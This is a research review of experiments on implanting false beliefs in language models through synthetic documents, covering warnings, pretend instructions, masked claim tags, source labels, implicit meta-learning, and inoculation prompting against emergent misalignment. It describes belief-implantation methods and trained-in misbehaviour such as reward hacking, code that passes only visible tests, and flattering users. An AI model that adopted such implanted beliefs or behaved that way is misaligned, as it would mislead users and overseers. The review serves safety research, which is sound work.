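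One suspicion was that training through a LoRA adapter changes how a model behaves while hardly changing its deeper knowledge of the world, so that the model learns to repeat the claim without believing it. Mayne and colleagues had found stable results across adapter ranks up to 64, the maximum that their fine-tuning service allowed. They agreed that someone should try full fine-tuning, though one of them would be surprised if it changed the outcome. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that full fine-tuning implants egregious claims more strongly than adapters do, which supports that expectation, although their documents had no labels.

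The objection about learning rates draws on a theory that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning when its steps are small enough and the data are well mixed. Coming to believe a claim because of documents that deny it doesn't look like a sound Bayesian update, so the fine-tuning may use steps that are too large and data that are too uniform for models to learn properly. Mayne and colleagues accept that changing the learning rate or spreading the documents out over pretraining could matter.

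Penman's experiments narrow this objection a little. His long runs used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which he calls standard for adapters, and half of their data was unrelated to the claim. His short runs used a learning rate ten times higher. Negations failed in both. But all of this is still fine-tuning on thousands of documents that make the same point, or on a handful of paraphrases repeated for 20 steps. The objection was about training on very varied data, where any one claim is a tiny part of the total.

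A third possibility is that the models have rarely seen documents annotated this way, so they have never learned what the annotations imply. Training them on many negated claims, together with other documents that coherently describe the same claims as false, could teach them. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this, with mixed to negative results. One of them thinks it might still work on a larger scale.

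Some readers asked whether people are any different from language models. People rate a statement as more truthful when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies of it with 31,184 participants. One of the researchers behind *Negation Neglect* considers this meta-analysis the best source on the question. As they understand the evidence, annotations like those in *Negation Neglect* cancel the effect in people, but they are unsure whether any of the studies lasted long enough for participants to forget the warning but still remember the claim.

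### Putting the claim in the prompt during training

Mayne and colleagues ran a short experiment that they left out of the paper. They turned each training example into a conversation in which the user's message contained a paragraph describing the claim and the assistant's reply was an entire document, as before. They computed the loss on the whole reply but not on the user's paragraph. After this training, the model did not take up the belief at all.

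The assistant's words still asserted the claim, and the model still learned to produce them, but it could now read the claim in the user's message instead of supplying it from its weights. A warning that the coming story is false gives the model much less help, if any. Unless the warning also describes the story, the model must still learn from somewhere else that the sprinter will be Ed Sheeran.

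## Pretend instructions and tags that keep a claim conditional

In several experiments, a false claim stayed tied to something in the training prompt. Researchers call this conditionalization, which means the model learns a claim or behaviour only for inputs that contain some feature of the training prompts. One example is the experiment that Mayne and colleagues left out of *Negation Neglect*, in which the user's message contained a paragraph about the claim. Content has leaked when it appears in answers to inputs without that feature. The methods that prevented leakage differ from a plain warning in several ways, and the experiments separate the effects of only some of these differences.

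### An instruction to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found the clearest case while testing warnings on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model on synthetic chats in which the assistant presents an implanted claim, such as the one about cake temperatures, as fact. Each chat began with a system prompt, the text developers normally use to set out how the assistant should behave. It contained the whole false account, labelled as false, and the instruction that "you must pretend as if these facts are true" while talking to the user. When the researchers removed the system prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe the claims, whether they were egregious, subtle or about events before its knowledge cutoff.

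They also put the instruction at the top of documents, after a summary of the false account. This eliminated belief in egregious claims and substantially lowered scores on the comparison of two accounts, but the model still partly believed the more plausible claims.

| Text in front of the claim during training | Format | Belief without that text |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of falsehood and a summary of the false account | Document | Lower for egregious claims only |
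| Summary of the false account and an instruction to pretend | Document | None for egregious claims, partly reduced for others |
| Notice of falsehood | Chat | Lower for egregious claims only |
| False account and an instruction to pretend | Chat | None |
| Paragraph describing the claim, left out of the loss | Chat | None |

The last row comes from Mayne and colleagues, and the others come from Slocum and colleagues. The two document rows suggest that the instruction has an effect of its own, since both kinds of document opened with a summary of the false account. Chat format also matters, because the same instruction worked better there, but it isn't enough by itself, since chats with only a notice of falsehood still implanted the plausible claims.

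In the successful pretend chats, the model's prompt contained both the instruction and the false account, and Slocum and colleagues did not test the two separately. Besides changing the format, the move from documents to chats put the account in a system prompt. Developers normally leave system prompts out of the training loss, but the researchers do not say whether they did so here.

### Whether a role absorbs the update

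Slocum and colleagues think the pretend instruction probably works because training then changes a part of the model that handles role-play and leaves its normal truthful behaviour unchanged. Once the instruction is gone, the model would answer as it did before it was trained on the claim. Inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted trait during training so that the trait shows less afterwards, depends on a similar separation. But the researchers' explanation is an interpretation of the test answers, and they did not measure where in the model the changes took place.

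Some independent evidence suggests that training a model to play a role can leave its factual beliefs mostly intact. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from particular periods, using 300 questions and answers for each. The models took on the character's identity in 98.4% of answers. The researchers then wrote a false belief from the character's time, such as that light travels through an aether, into the model's own reply and asked whether it was sure. The model defended the false belief 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew the false claim while staying in character.

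The prompt that set up the character was still present during these tests, so they show that a model can play a role without being committed to the character's beliefs, but not whether it keeps those beliefs when the role ends. The model was also already familiar with Darwin's views from pretraining, unlike the claim about Sheeran's medal. A more intensive method made the models much more committed. Sturgeon and colleagues trained them to prefer answers that fitted a written constitution for the character, and then trained them on self-descriptions in the character's voice. After this, the models defended the false beliefs 62.3% of the time.

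A simpler explanation doesn't involve a role, and it applies equally to the paragraph in the user's message. If the prompt already contains the false account, the model can predict the assistant's words by following the prompt, so storing the claim in the weights would do little to improve its predictions. This explanation fits Mayne and colleagues' experiment more naturally than role-play does, since they mention no instruction to pretend, although an assistant that turns a user's description into an article could be seen as playing a ghostwriter.

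A prompt that tells the model to pretend, but doesn't state the false claim, could distinguish between the two explanations. If the model learns the claim as part of a role, the claim should stay conditional on the prompt. If the claim stays conditional only when the prompt states it, the model should also assert it without the prompt. Neither group ran this test. It would be especially informative about fiction, because the label "a novel" tells readers to expect a story without revealing the plot.

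### One tag for thousands of claims

Sutradhar and Roger developed prompt-conditioned SDF, in which a single model takes any claim from a tag in its system prompt. Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every set of false beliefs.

Their main training run, on Qwen3-8B, used 1,025 claims with roughly 500 documents each. Each document follows a system prompt that has the document's claim inside the tag. In one example, the claim is that the Juno probe found in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared, and the document is a nostalgic farewell to the storm. That system prompt is 45 tokens long and the document is 187. The researchers computed the loss only on the documents.

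To see why this matters, write $c$ for the tagged claim and $x$ for the document. Training on both would minimise

$$-\log p_\theta(c, x) = -\log p_\theta(c) - \log p_\theta(x \mid c).$$

The first term rewards the model for producing the claim without earlier text that suggests it, which pushes the model to store the claim in its weights. Masking the tag (leaving its tokens out of the loss) removes this term, so training only rewards the model for writing a document that fits a claim already in its context.

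Masking the tag can't by itself guarantee that the claim stays conditional. Because the document repeats the claim, the model could still improve its predictions by learning that the Great Red Spot is gone, whatever the tag contains. Training on many claims gives the model an alternative, since learning to write in line with the tag helps it predict every document. Sutradhar and Roger did not train a version with the tag included in the loss, so the case for masking rests on this reasoning rather than a direct comparison.

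They also added documents with true claims in the tag, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign that the following text was false. To show the model how to behave when there was no relevant claim in a tag, they added ordinary instructions with answers from the original model. These had no tag, an empty tag or a tag with an irrelevant claim. Chats made up only 5.6% of the training examples, and the rest were documents.

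The method worked on claims that the model had never trained on. When the tag contained one of these held-out claims, the original model's belief rate on simple questions about it was 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after training on 10,000, growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of claims. These held-out claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower but followed the same trend, rising from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000.

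The rate of 0.86 shows that the model had learned a general rule for using the tag. It is not leakage, because the tag was present and the model was supposed to believe the claim. The number of claims seems to matter more for learning this rule than the number of documents per claim. In a run with only 40 claims, going from 100 to 500 documents per claim raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, treated the tag differently. After similar training, it acted on the tagged claim in about 90% of its answers, but in most of them it cited the tag or the prompt as its source. It used the claim without citing either in never more than 20% of answers. The model mostly followed the tag and kept track of where the information came from, which would be a good way to treat fiction but was not what the researchers wanted.

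### When the tagged claims leak

Sutradhar and Roger looked for a learning rate that raised belief when the claim was in the tag but not when the tag was absent. They compared $6 \times 10^{-5}$, $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ and $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. With the false claim in the tag, all three rates led to the same level of belief within 64 training steps. Without the tag, belief at the lowest rate stayed at the untrained model's level at every checkpoint, but both higher rates made the model believe the claim.

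When the tag contained the true version of a claim, the model did not assert the false version at any of the three rates, so the higher rates were not simply making it more likely to assert falsehoods. General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation, because fewer than 4% of answers were degenerate at each rate.

This is the best evidence so far that the learning rate can determine whether a claim leaks, and it gives some support to readers of *Negation Neglect* who suspected that a lower rate might help. But a low rate was not enough. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained on the tagged documents alone, without the ordinary instructions or additional questions and answers. Belief without the tag was 0.56 even at $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and rose to 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher rates, so masking the tag did not contain the claims either.

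This result persuaded Sutradhar and Roger to include the ordinary instructions. The instructions probably mattered because they included examples without a tag, which trained the model to keep its original behaviour when there is no tag. The comparison can't confirm this because it changed the instructions together with the questions and answers. The researchers showed that training on more claims makes the tag work better on new claims, but they did not report how leakage varies with the number of training claims.

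Penman's long runs make it less likely that a plain warning would work with a small learning rate. Negations failed in those runs on the same model at a slightly lower learning rate, even with unrelated text mixed in. This isn't conclusive, because learning rates are not strictly comparable between training set-ups. But it suggests that small learning rates and unmarked examples help when the frame gives the model something it can use to predict the document, such as the claim itself, and may do little when the frame only denies what follows.

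### A tag that limits mentions but not belief

The standard SDF recipe of Slocum and colleagues also masks a tag at the top of each document, but that tag only limits stray mentions of the claim and doesn't remove the belief. The tag is the same short string in every document and contains no information about the claim.

A method that Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, developed for a different purpose helps explain this. They wanted to teach Llama 2 models from medical textbooks without making them inclined to talk about medicine all the time. Before each passage they put a sentence identifying it as an excerpt from a medical textbook, and they masked that sentence. If $c$ is the property of being medical text, which anyone can infer from the passage $x$, then

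$$\log p(x) = \log p(c) + \log p(x \mid c).$$

Ordinary fine-tuning can improve both terms. It makes medical text more likely in general, and it teaches the model to predict how medical text continues. When the prompt already supplies $c$, raising $p(c)$ does not reduce the training loss.

The experiments supported this. Ordinary fine-tuning made medical topics much more likely even in neutral contexts, but fine-tuning with the masked sentence hardly changed their probability. The model still learned the facts. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the masked sentence on 13 textbooks in turn, then tested it on quiz questions without the sentence. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.5%, about the same as the 60.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

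The content of the label hardly mattered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the sentence with a random string of letters and digits, accuracy reached 60.1% and the tendency to talk about medicine stayed low. The string made technological words more likely before training and medical words more likely afterwards, so the model had learned to associate it with medical text.

A model can recall facts without such a label because the surrounding words already identify the question. "The capital city of England is" is enough to predict "London", so a label that is the same on every passage adds nothing. The label does help predict a passage's topic, which is harder to predict from the opening words. Similarly, a fiction label that is the same on thousands of novels might teach a model not to start telling a story unprompted, but the model could still repeat claims from the novels when asked about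 the people in them. But novels differ from textbooks in many other ways, and Zhang and colleagues did not test fiction.

Slocum and colleagues found further evidence that mentioning a claim and believing it are separate effects. They told their models that their recent training had included some false information and asked what it was. Models trained without the tag or the ordinary web text sometimes named the implanted topic. These models named it about as often when told the information was true, so they were apparently naming something prominent in their training rather than something they suspected was false. Using both the tag and the web text almost eliminated these answers, although the models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

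They also tried masking more informative text, such as a summary of the document, its first third, or a question the document might answer. Some of these versions also lowered belief, as one would expect if a prompt that reveals more of the claim leaves less for the model to store in its weights. This is a disadvantage for someone trying to implant a belief, and the short tag offered a better balance.

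### Changing the updates instead of the text

Penman's Goggles module makes a model keep treating documents as fiction without any label in the text. It attaches a small network to each adapter. During training, this network takes as input the model's activations, the adapter's current output and the incoming gradient (the signal for how the weights should change). It then adds a correction to the gradient before the optimiser updates the weights. Penman removes the module after training, leaving an ordinary adapter.

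The module must first be trained to make the right corrections. Penman assembled about 40,000 documents on some 4,000 made-up subjects and added four of the six sets of claims from *Negation Neglect*. He put the source text in Qwen3-8B's prompt, with a note that it was fictional, and had the model answer questions about it. He then trained the module so that a model trained through it would give similar answers without the prompt. Unrelated questions helped keep the model's other behaviour unchanged, as ordinary instructions do in prompt-conditioned SDF. This preparation took about 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, but the finished module works on new documents.

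Penman had kept two sets of claims out of this preparation, one about Sheeran and one about the dentist. The model treated the content as fictional in 94% of answers about Sheeran and 76% of answers about the dentist, far more than after ordinary training on documents with negations. Another version of the module taught the model to attribute the content to a safety evaluation by the research group Redwood Research, and the model did so in 99% and 90% of answers, respectively. The method therefore isn't specific to fiction.

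Penman also compared Goggles with in-context distillation, which trains a model to match the answers it would give with the frame in its prompt. Distillation reached 95% for Sheeran and 100% for the dentist, but it requires new questions and answers for every claim, while Goggles requires them only during its preparation.

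## Whether models learn which sources to discount

Zhang and colleagues put the same label on every passage from medical textbooks, and the model still learned the facts. A label that appears on documents about many subjects could work differently. If the claims in those documents regularly failed to help the model predict other text, it might come to learn less from anything with that label, whether or not it understood the label's words.

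Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an effect of this kind in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* and named it implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary training produces it without a special algorithm. The idea comes from this work, which first circulated in 2023.

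### Two random tags

The researchers took 4,000 famous people and six facts about each, such as occupation, nationality and century of birth. They replaced each name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Short separate documents, called definitions, linked each alias to a name. Every definition opened with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Neither tag meant anything to the model beforehand, so any difference in how it treated them had to come from training.

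They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The tags in this example are "qwerty" and "asdfgh".

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 definition | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | asdfgh abc Socrates |
| Stage 1 answers | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Stage 2 definition | qwerty bgn Darwin | asdfgh qwe Curie |
| Stage 2 answers | None | None |

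Stage 1 had 1,000 people for each tag. Absorbing the definition of xyz helped the model predict the answers about xyz, because they fit Cleopatra, but the answers about abc never fit Socrates, so absorbing that definition could only make its predictions worse. Stage 2 introduced new people and new aliases, 320 for each tag, with definitions but no answers, so the loss gave the model no reason to treat the tags differently. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases.

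The model's answers matched the definitions more often when the definitions carried the reliable tag. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with fresh tags, aliases and groups of people, and describe the difference as small but significant. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model could reproduce both about equally well, but it relied more on the reliably tagged ones when answering questions. Ideally, a fiction label would also make a model rely less on a text when answering questions, even if the model could reproduce it.

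The model still absorbed part of the unreliable definitions. In stage 1, it did slightly worse on aliases with a misleading definition than on aliases with no definition, even though it was also training on answers that contradicted the misleading definition. The researchers suspect that seeing the alias next to the name was enough to create an association.

They also varied how well the tag predicted whether a definition was right. When half the definitions under each tag were right, the model ignored the tags. When 95% of the definitions under the reliable tag were right and 95% of those under the unreliable tag were wrong, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fit the answers. It absorbed misleading definitions under the reliable tag more than accurate ones under the unreliable tag.

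### When the effect appears

The effect first became noticeable in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This might be because larger models know more of the facts the task depends on, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK, rather than because they are better at judging sources. The researchers also found a weak version of the effect in a tiny model that they trained from scratch on number puzzles, and another in an image classifier, so it does not require a large language model or pretraining on ordinary text.

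The effect depended heavily on word order and was clear only when the name came last in the definition. When the alias came after the name, the model mostly failed to answer at all. This fits the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came at the end, after the alias and the name, the effect vanished on direct questions about the name and was weaker on questions about the facts. This makes sense because a model predicts each word from the words before it, so a tag at the end can't change how it predicts the name. For the same reason, a note saying that a story was invented may do less after the story than before it.

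In stage 2, the researchers included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about names, the model did better with these than with definitions under the reliable tag, and this result has no explanation. The model may have learned mainly to distrust the unreliable tag, but that wouldn't explain why it did worse with the reliable tag than with an unknown one. When the researchers combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

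### Two proposed mechanisms

The first explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. Let $g_d$ be the gradient from the definition "qwerty bgn Darwin", and $g_q$ the gradient from a question about bgn with its correct answer. Their alignment is the cosine similarity

$$\cos(g_d, g_q) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_d \rVert \, \lVert g_q \rVert}.$$

Alignment between a definition and a related question is high when a training step that teaches the model the definition also improves its answer to the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured alignment after stage 1, on definitions the model had not yet trained on, and found it was higher for those with the reliable tag. Stage 1 had therefore left the model in a state where learning a new definition would affect its related answers more if the definition looked reliable.

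Ordinary training might have this effect because updates on small batches tend to favour weights at which the gradients of different batches agree. This tendency weakens as batches get larger. Implicit meta-learning also weakened with larger batches, and nearly disappeared when each update used the whole dataset. However, the model also did worse on everything with large batches, so the test isn't conclusive. The alignment result also depends on the measure, since squared distances between gradients showed either no difference or a difference in the opposite direction. The researchers attribute this to larger gradients under the reliable tag.

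The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, and learn to look up only the reliable ones when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a definition's tag from the model's internal activations during a question about the alias. The probe failed with the standard word order, even though the model treated the two tags differently, so the model probably does not recall the tag and then decide whether to use the definition. It could still have learned to look only where reliable definitions are stored.

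The explanations are compatible but imply different things about labelled fiction. If the cause is poor gradient alignment, the model would never properly connect the content to the questions it bears on, whereas if the cause is selective retrieval, the content would be in the weights and another prompt might elicit it.

The researchers also considered whether the tags had come to mean something like "is" and "is not". They trained a model on stage 2 definitions alone, with those words as the tags. The model did better on the "is" statements when asked for a name, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. A marker with a familiar meaning therefore produced only part of the effect. This fits poorly with the success of local negation in *Negation Neglect*, but definitions of a few words are very different from whole articles that treat a claim as a myth.

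### Choosing between sources that disagree

The effect of a source's reliability looks much stronger when the model has two versions to choose from. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 contradictory descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source, and the researchers varied how often these agreed with TechNews. They then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots. The model gave the TechNews version 98% of the time when the unsourced descriptions always agreed with TechNews, 100% when they agreed 90% of the time, 92% at 75% agreement, and 60% at 50% agreement, where neither source was more reliable.

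In this experiment the model always had a credible alternative to the unreliable version, but in stage 2 of the alias experiment the unreliable definition was the only information about its alias. Stories about invented people are usually more like the alias experiment, because no reliable source gives another account of them. The unsourced descriptions may also have taught the model which version to give when no outlet is named, so it could have learned both versions fully and recalled the right one.

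Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested a case closer to fiction. They invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in different styles. A newspaper-style text might say that Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012, and a novel-style text beginning "Once upon a time" that she was born in Paris in 1803. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both, then checked which version it assigned a higher probability.

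| Styles in conflict | Preference for the style named first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

A score of 50% would mean no preference. The model discounted the novel style a little, even when the test sentences were in novel style (64.8%). However, it discounted novels no more than social media posts, so it seems to have responded to informality rather than to signs that a text is fiction. The preference is also too weak to reliably keep fiction out of a model's beliefs, since the model still favoured the novel's version in more than a third of the comparisons with newspapers.

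Li and colleagues think such preferences arise because some styles agree with the rest of the training data more often than others. They tested this by adding neutral biographies that supported the newspaper or novel version. When both had equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared, and when the novel version had nine times as much support, the model preferred novels. The model also learned to favour whichever group of invented newspaper names the other biographies supported, and could learn that issues of a newspaper numbered below 1,000 were more reliable than later ones. When the newspaper's name came at the end of the biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups, which matches the word-order result above.

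### Source tags in pretraining

All of these experiments fine-tuned existing models, except the small ones that trained models from scratch. Several groups have labelled documents with their sources during pretraining, mostly to make training more efficient.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on synthetic biographies. One eighth of the text was useful biographies, about people who appeared repeatedly. The rest was junk, about a very large number of people who rarely recurred. With 100 exposures to each useful biography, the junk cut the useful knowledge the models stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2, and with 300 exposures the loss disappeared. Labelling the junk also worked, provided that each piece had its own unique token.

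The models learned from the token which biographies were useful, without being told. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that adding domain names to web pages would help in the same way. But "useful" here means that the content recurs, whether or not it is true. A label on a popular fictional world would mark text full of recurring names and events, so by this standard the model should learn that text thoroughly.

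Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the source website's domain name before each document for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%, computing the loss only on the documents. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test performance of an ordinarily trained one while using 33% less data. Without the final phase, it averaged 50.3 on prompts with no domain name, against 55.7 for ordinary training, so what it learned from labelled documents did not fully carry over to unlabelled text. *Conditional Language Learning with Context* found no such drop when fine-tuning on textbooks. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) avoids the separate phase by leaving the label off 10% of documents throughout training.

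The model also learned what to expect from different websites. On common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with the domain of a trivia site in the prompt and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. This suggests that the model adjusts its answers to the stated source, but doesn't show that it learned less from 4chan during training. Average performance stayed the same when the researchers replaced each domain name with a random string, which showed only which documents came from the same site. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from the model learning to prioritise useful sources, or just from organising the data better without judging the sources. The random-string result fits both explanations, because a model could learn a source's worth from its documents.

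A simple label for fiction might not provide even this benefit. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) compared labels of different precision. With full web addresses or fine-grained quality scores, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed only 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that normally took 100 billion. Rounding the quality scores to three levels removed the advantage, and so did using labels from a fixed set of topics and formats. But their data consisted only of educational web pages, which differ from one another much less than a novel differs from an encyclopedia, so the three levels had little to separate.

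Labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models pretrained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short excerpt. A model trained only on labelled satire might be worse at recognising satire without a label.

The closest thing to a test of whether pretraining labels keep facts tied to their source concerns geography. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) pretrained models on English-language news, with and without each article's web address, country and continent. They tested the models on 1,700 pairs of questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. All the models compared were given the country in the prompt. With the labels, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the locally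 correct answer to both questions rose from 6.0% to 7.8% at 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% at 3 billion. Labels in pretraining therefore make a model's facts only slightly more conditional on their origin, and going from 1 to 3 billion parameters made much more difference.

Developers already use such labels on a large scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes starting each training text with a line that gives its content type, language, domain and source. The loss included this line at first, but the developers masked it later, once they expected the model to have learned to use it. Their examples of content types are code, books, papers and web pages, so a novel and a textbook would have the same type, and only the domain or source could distinguish them.

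### Whether models will see through fabricated stories

These findings have become part of a dispute about training models on invented stories of well-behaved AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. They report that adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, and that adding documents about aligned AI reduced it. Models of this size, at least, did not discount the documents enough to cancel their influence.

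*Alignment pretraining could backfire* predicts that more capable models will learn which sources to discount, and relies on Krasheninnikov and colleagues for the claim that models learn to judge a document's quality. One researcher objected in a published reply that the apparent credibility of sources had almost no effect on the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted. The essay's author answered that the amounts of training text are too different to compare. Alignment pretraining used about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, compared with 20 million for each implanted belief and perhaps 2 million in the alias experiment.

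The difference in scale doesn't favour either side. A larger set of fabricated documents gives the model more opportunities to learn what they have in common, but it also contains more documents that support one another. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, that kind of support made models trust a source. The alias experiment showed discounting when other training text contradicted the tagged claims, whereas stories about a helpful AI that nobody else mentions are isolated rather than contradicted.

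Another reader doubted that a model could discount the stories, because it would have to recognise them during pretraining, or remember them in detail later and reason about where they came from. By then it would have trained on many other synthetic texts, with no obvious reason to single these out. The essay's author agrees that a model does not recognise the stories during pretraining, but expects real and invented documents to leave different traces in the model, which the assistant could use once later training has formed its personality. No experiment has tested this, and the author describes the evidence as weak.

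Both sides of the exchange support telling the model that the stories are synthetic. The researcher who replied doubts that this would make the stories less effective. The experiments with warnings and fiction labels give some reason to agree, though they mostly tested facts rather than character.

### What the marker predicted

Models can learn to distrust text marked with a meaningless string but still believe a document that opens with a warning that it is false. These findings are easier to reconcile if a marker's effect depends on whether it predicted anything in earlier training. The string appeared on 1,000 definitions, and other documents contradicted all of them. In the experiments with warnings, all the documents about a claim carried the same kind of notice, and disbelieving what followed did not help the model predict any other fine-tuning text. It may not have helped in pretraining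 either, since a web page that begins by calling a claim false usually goes on to argue against it.

Training does not by itself teach a model which sources to distrust. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest of the main set of models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, and the small shortfall came from differences in length. One false rule of a different kind did slightly worse than the correct rule, so consistency does not fully protect a falsehood from being discounted. But models usually learn a coherent falsehood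 as they would any other regularity.

Models also handle statements about reliability poorly when these are in the prompt. Suppose a predictor picks the right option on a four-option question with probability $r$, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other three. By Bayes' rule, its advice should change the log-odds of the option it picks by

$$\log \frac{3r}{1-r},$$

which is zero at $r = 25\%$ and negative below that. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models such advice with different stated reliabilities. Both moved substantially towards the suggested answer at 25%, and even when the prompt put the predictor's reliability at 0%. In a study of documents retrieved to help a model answer, *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) found that models never used source names unprompted, and did so in only 3% of cases when told to. It offers the same explanation, that source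 names are common in training data but judging their reliability "was never a prediction target".

Adding the names of respected institutions to synthetic documents did not strengthen belief, which is a difficulty for this explanation because those names should have predicted something in pretraining. Repetition may be the reason. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 open models preferred information in their prompts from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's version reversed the preference. If training works similarly, the reputation of a claim's supposed source would have little effect when 40,000 documents all repeat the claim.

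## Frames that change how trained behaviour generalizes

Training text can demonstrate behaviour as well as state facts, for instance in transcripts of an assistant that writes insecure code or flatters its users. A frame that requests the unwanted behaviour, known as inoculation prompting, often keeps it from spreading beyond the examples. Warnings against the behaviour have been much less effective, and in at least one model they made almost no difference.

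### Asking for the unwanted trait

Two groups introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took short maths problems and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when users asked about other things. The researchers then added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, without changing the answers, and removed the prompt for testing. The model trained this way answered in English, often in capitals, although none of its training answers were in English. When they used a training prompt about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

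The method also works when the two traits appear in separate examples. A model trained on half Spanish and half French answers answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included a request for Spanish, the trained model reliably answered in French.

A more practical use of such frames is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues produced it with separate datasets of insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and eccentric tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misalignment in all three cases, but the models still wrote insecure code, hacked rewards or expressed odd tastes when tested without the prompt.

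Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings, mostly on smaller models.

| Training data | Request added during training | Behaviour without the request |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that fails on all other inputs | More correct solutions and less hacking |
| Restaurant reviews where mentions of ambiance go with high scores | Expect higher scores for ambiance | Less reliance on the false pattern |
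| Maths chats that praise a user who is always right | Behave as if the user is right | Less agreement with wrong answers, slightly worse maths |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Write a mean reply | Less toxic and slightly more persuasive |

The exact wording can matter a lot. In the maths chats, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the request much less effective.

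### Why a request can prevent learning

Tan and colleagues suggest that a request works by making the training answers less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change. Wichers and colleagues expected requests to work best when they already bring out the trait in the model before training. Across many requests, the correlation between how strongly a request did this and how well it inoculated was 0.57 for the maths chats, 0.57 for code with the model Mixtral, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for reviews. The pattern did not hold for code with Qwen 2 7B, a model without instruction training, because some requests inoculated well even though none made it hack before training.

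They also sketch a simple mathematical model. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows a trait in context $C$. The original model is $M_0$, and $M_s$ is the model after training with request $s$. The ordinary context is $C_0$, $C_s$ is the context with the request, and $T^*$ is the level of the trait in the training data. If training makes the model match the data, the trait changes by $T^* - T(M_0, C_s)$ when the request is present. If a share $k$ of this change carries over to ordinary prompts, then

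$$T(M_s, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0) = k\,\bigl[T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\bigr].$$

A model that already speaks Spanish whenever a prompt requests it has nothing more to learn, so the bracket is zero and its ordinary behaviour stays the same. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was close to 1 for a range of traits, so the change carried over almost completely to ordinary behaviour. The request worked by making the change smaller.

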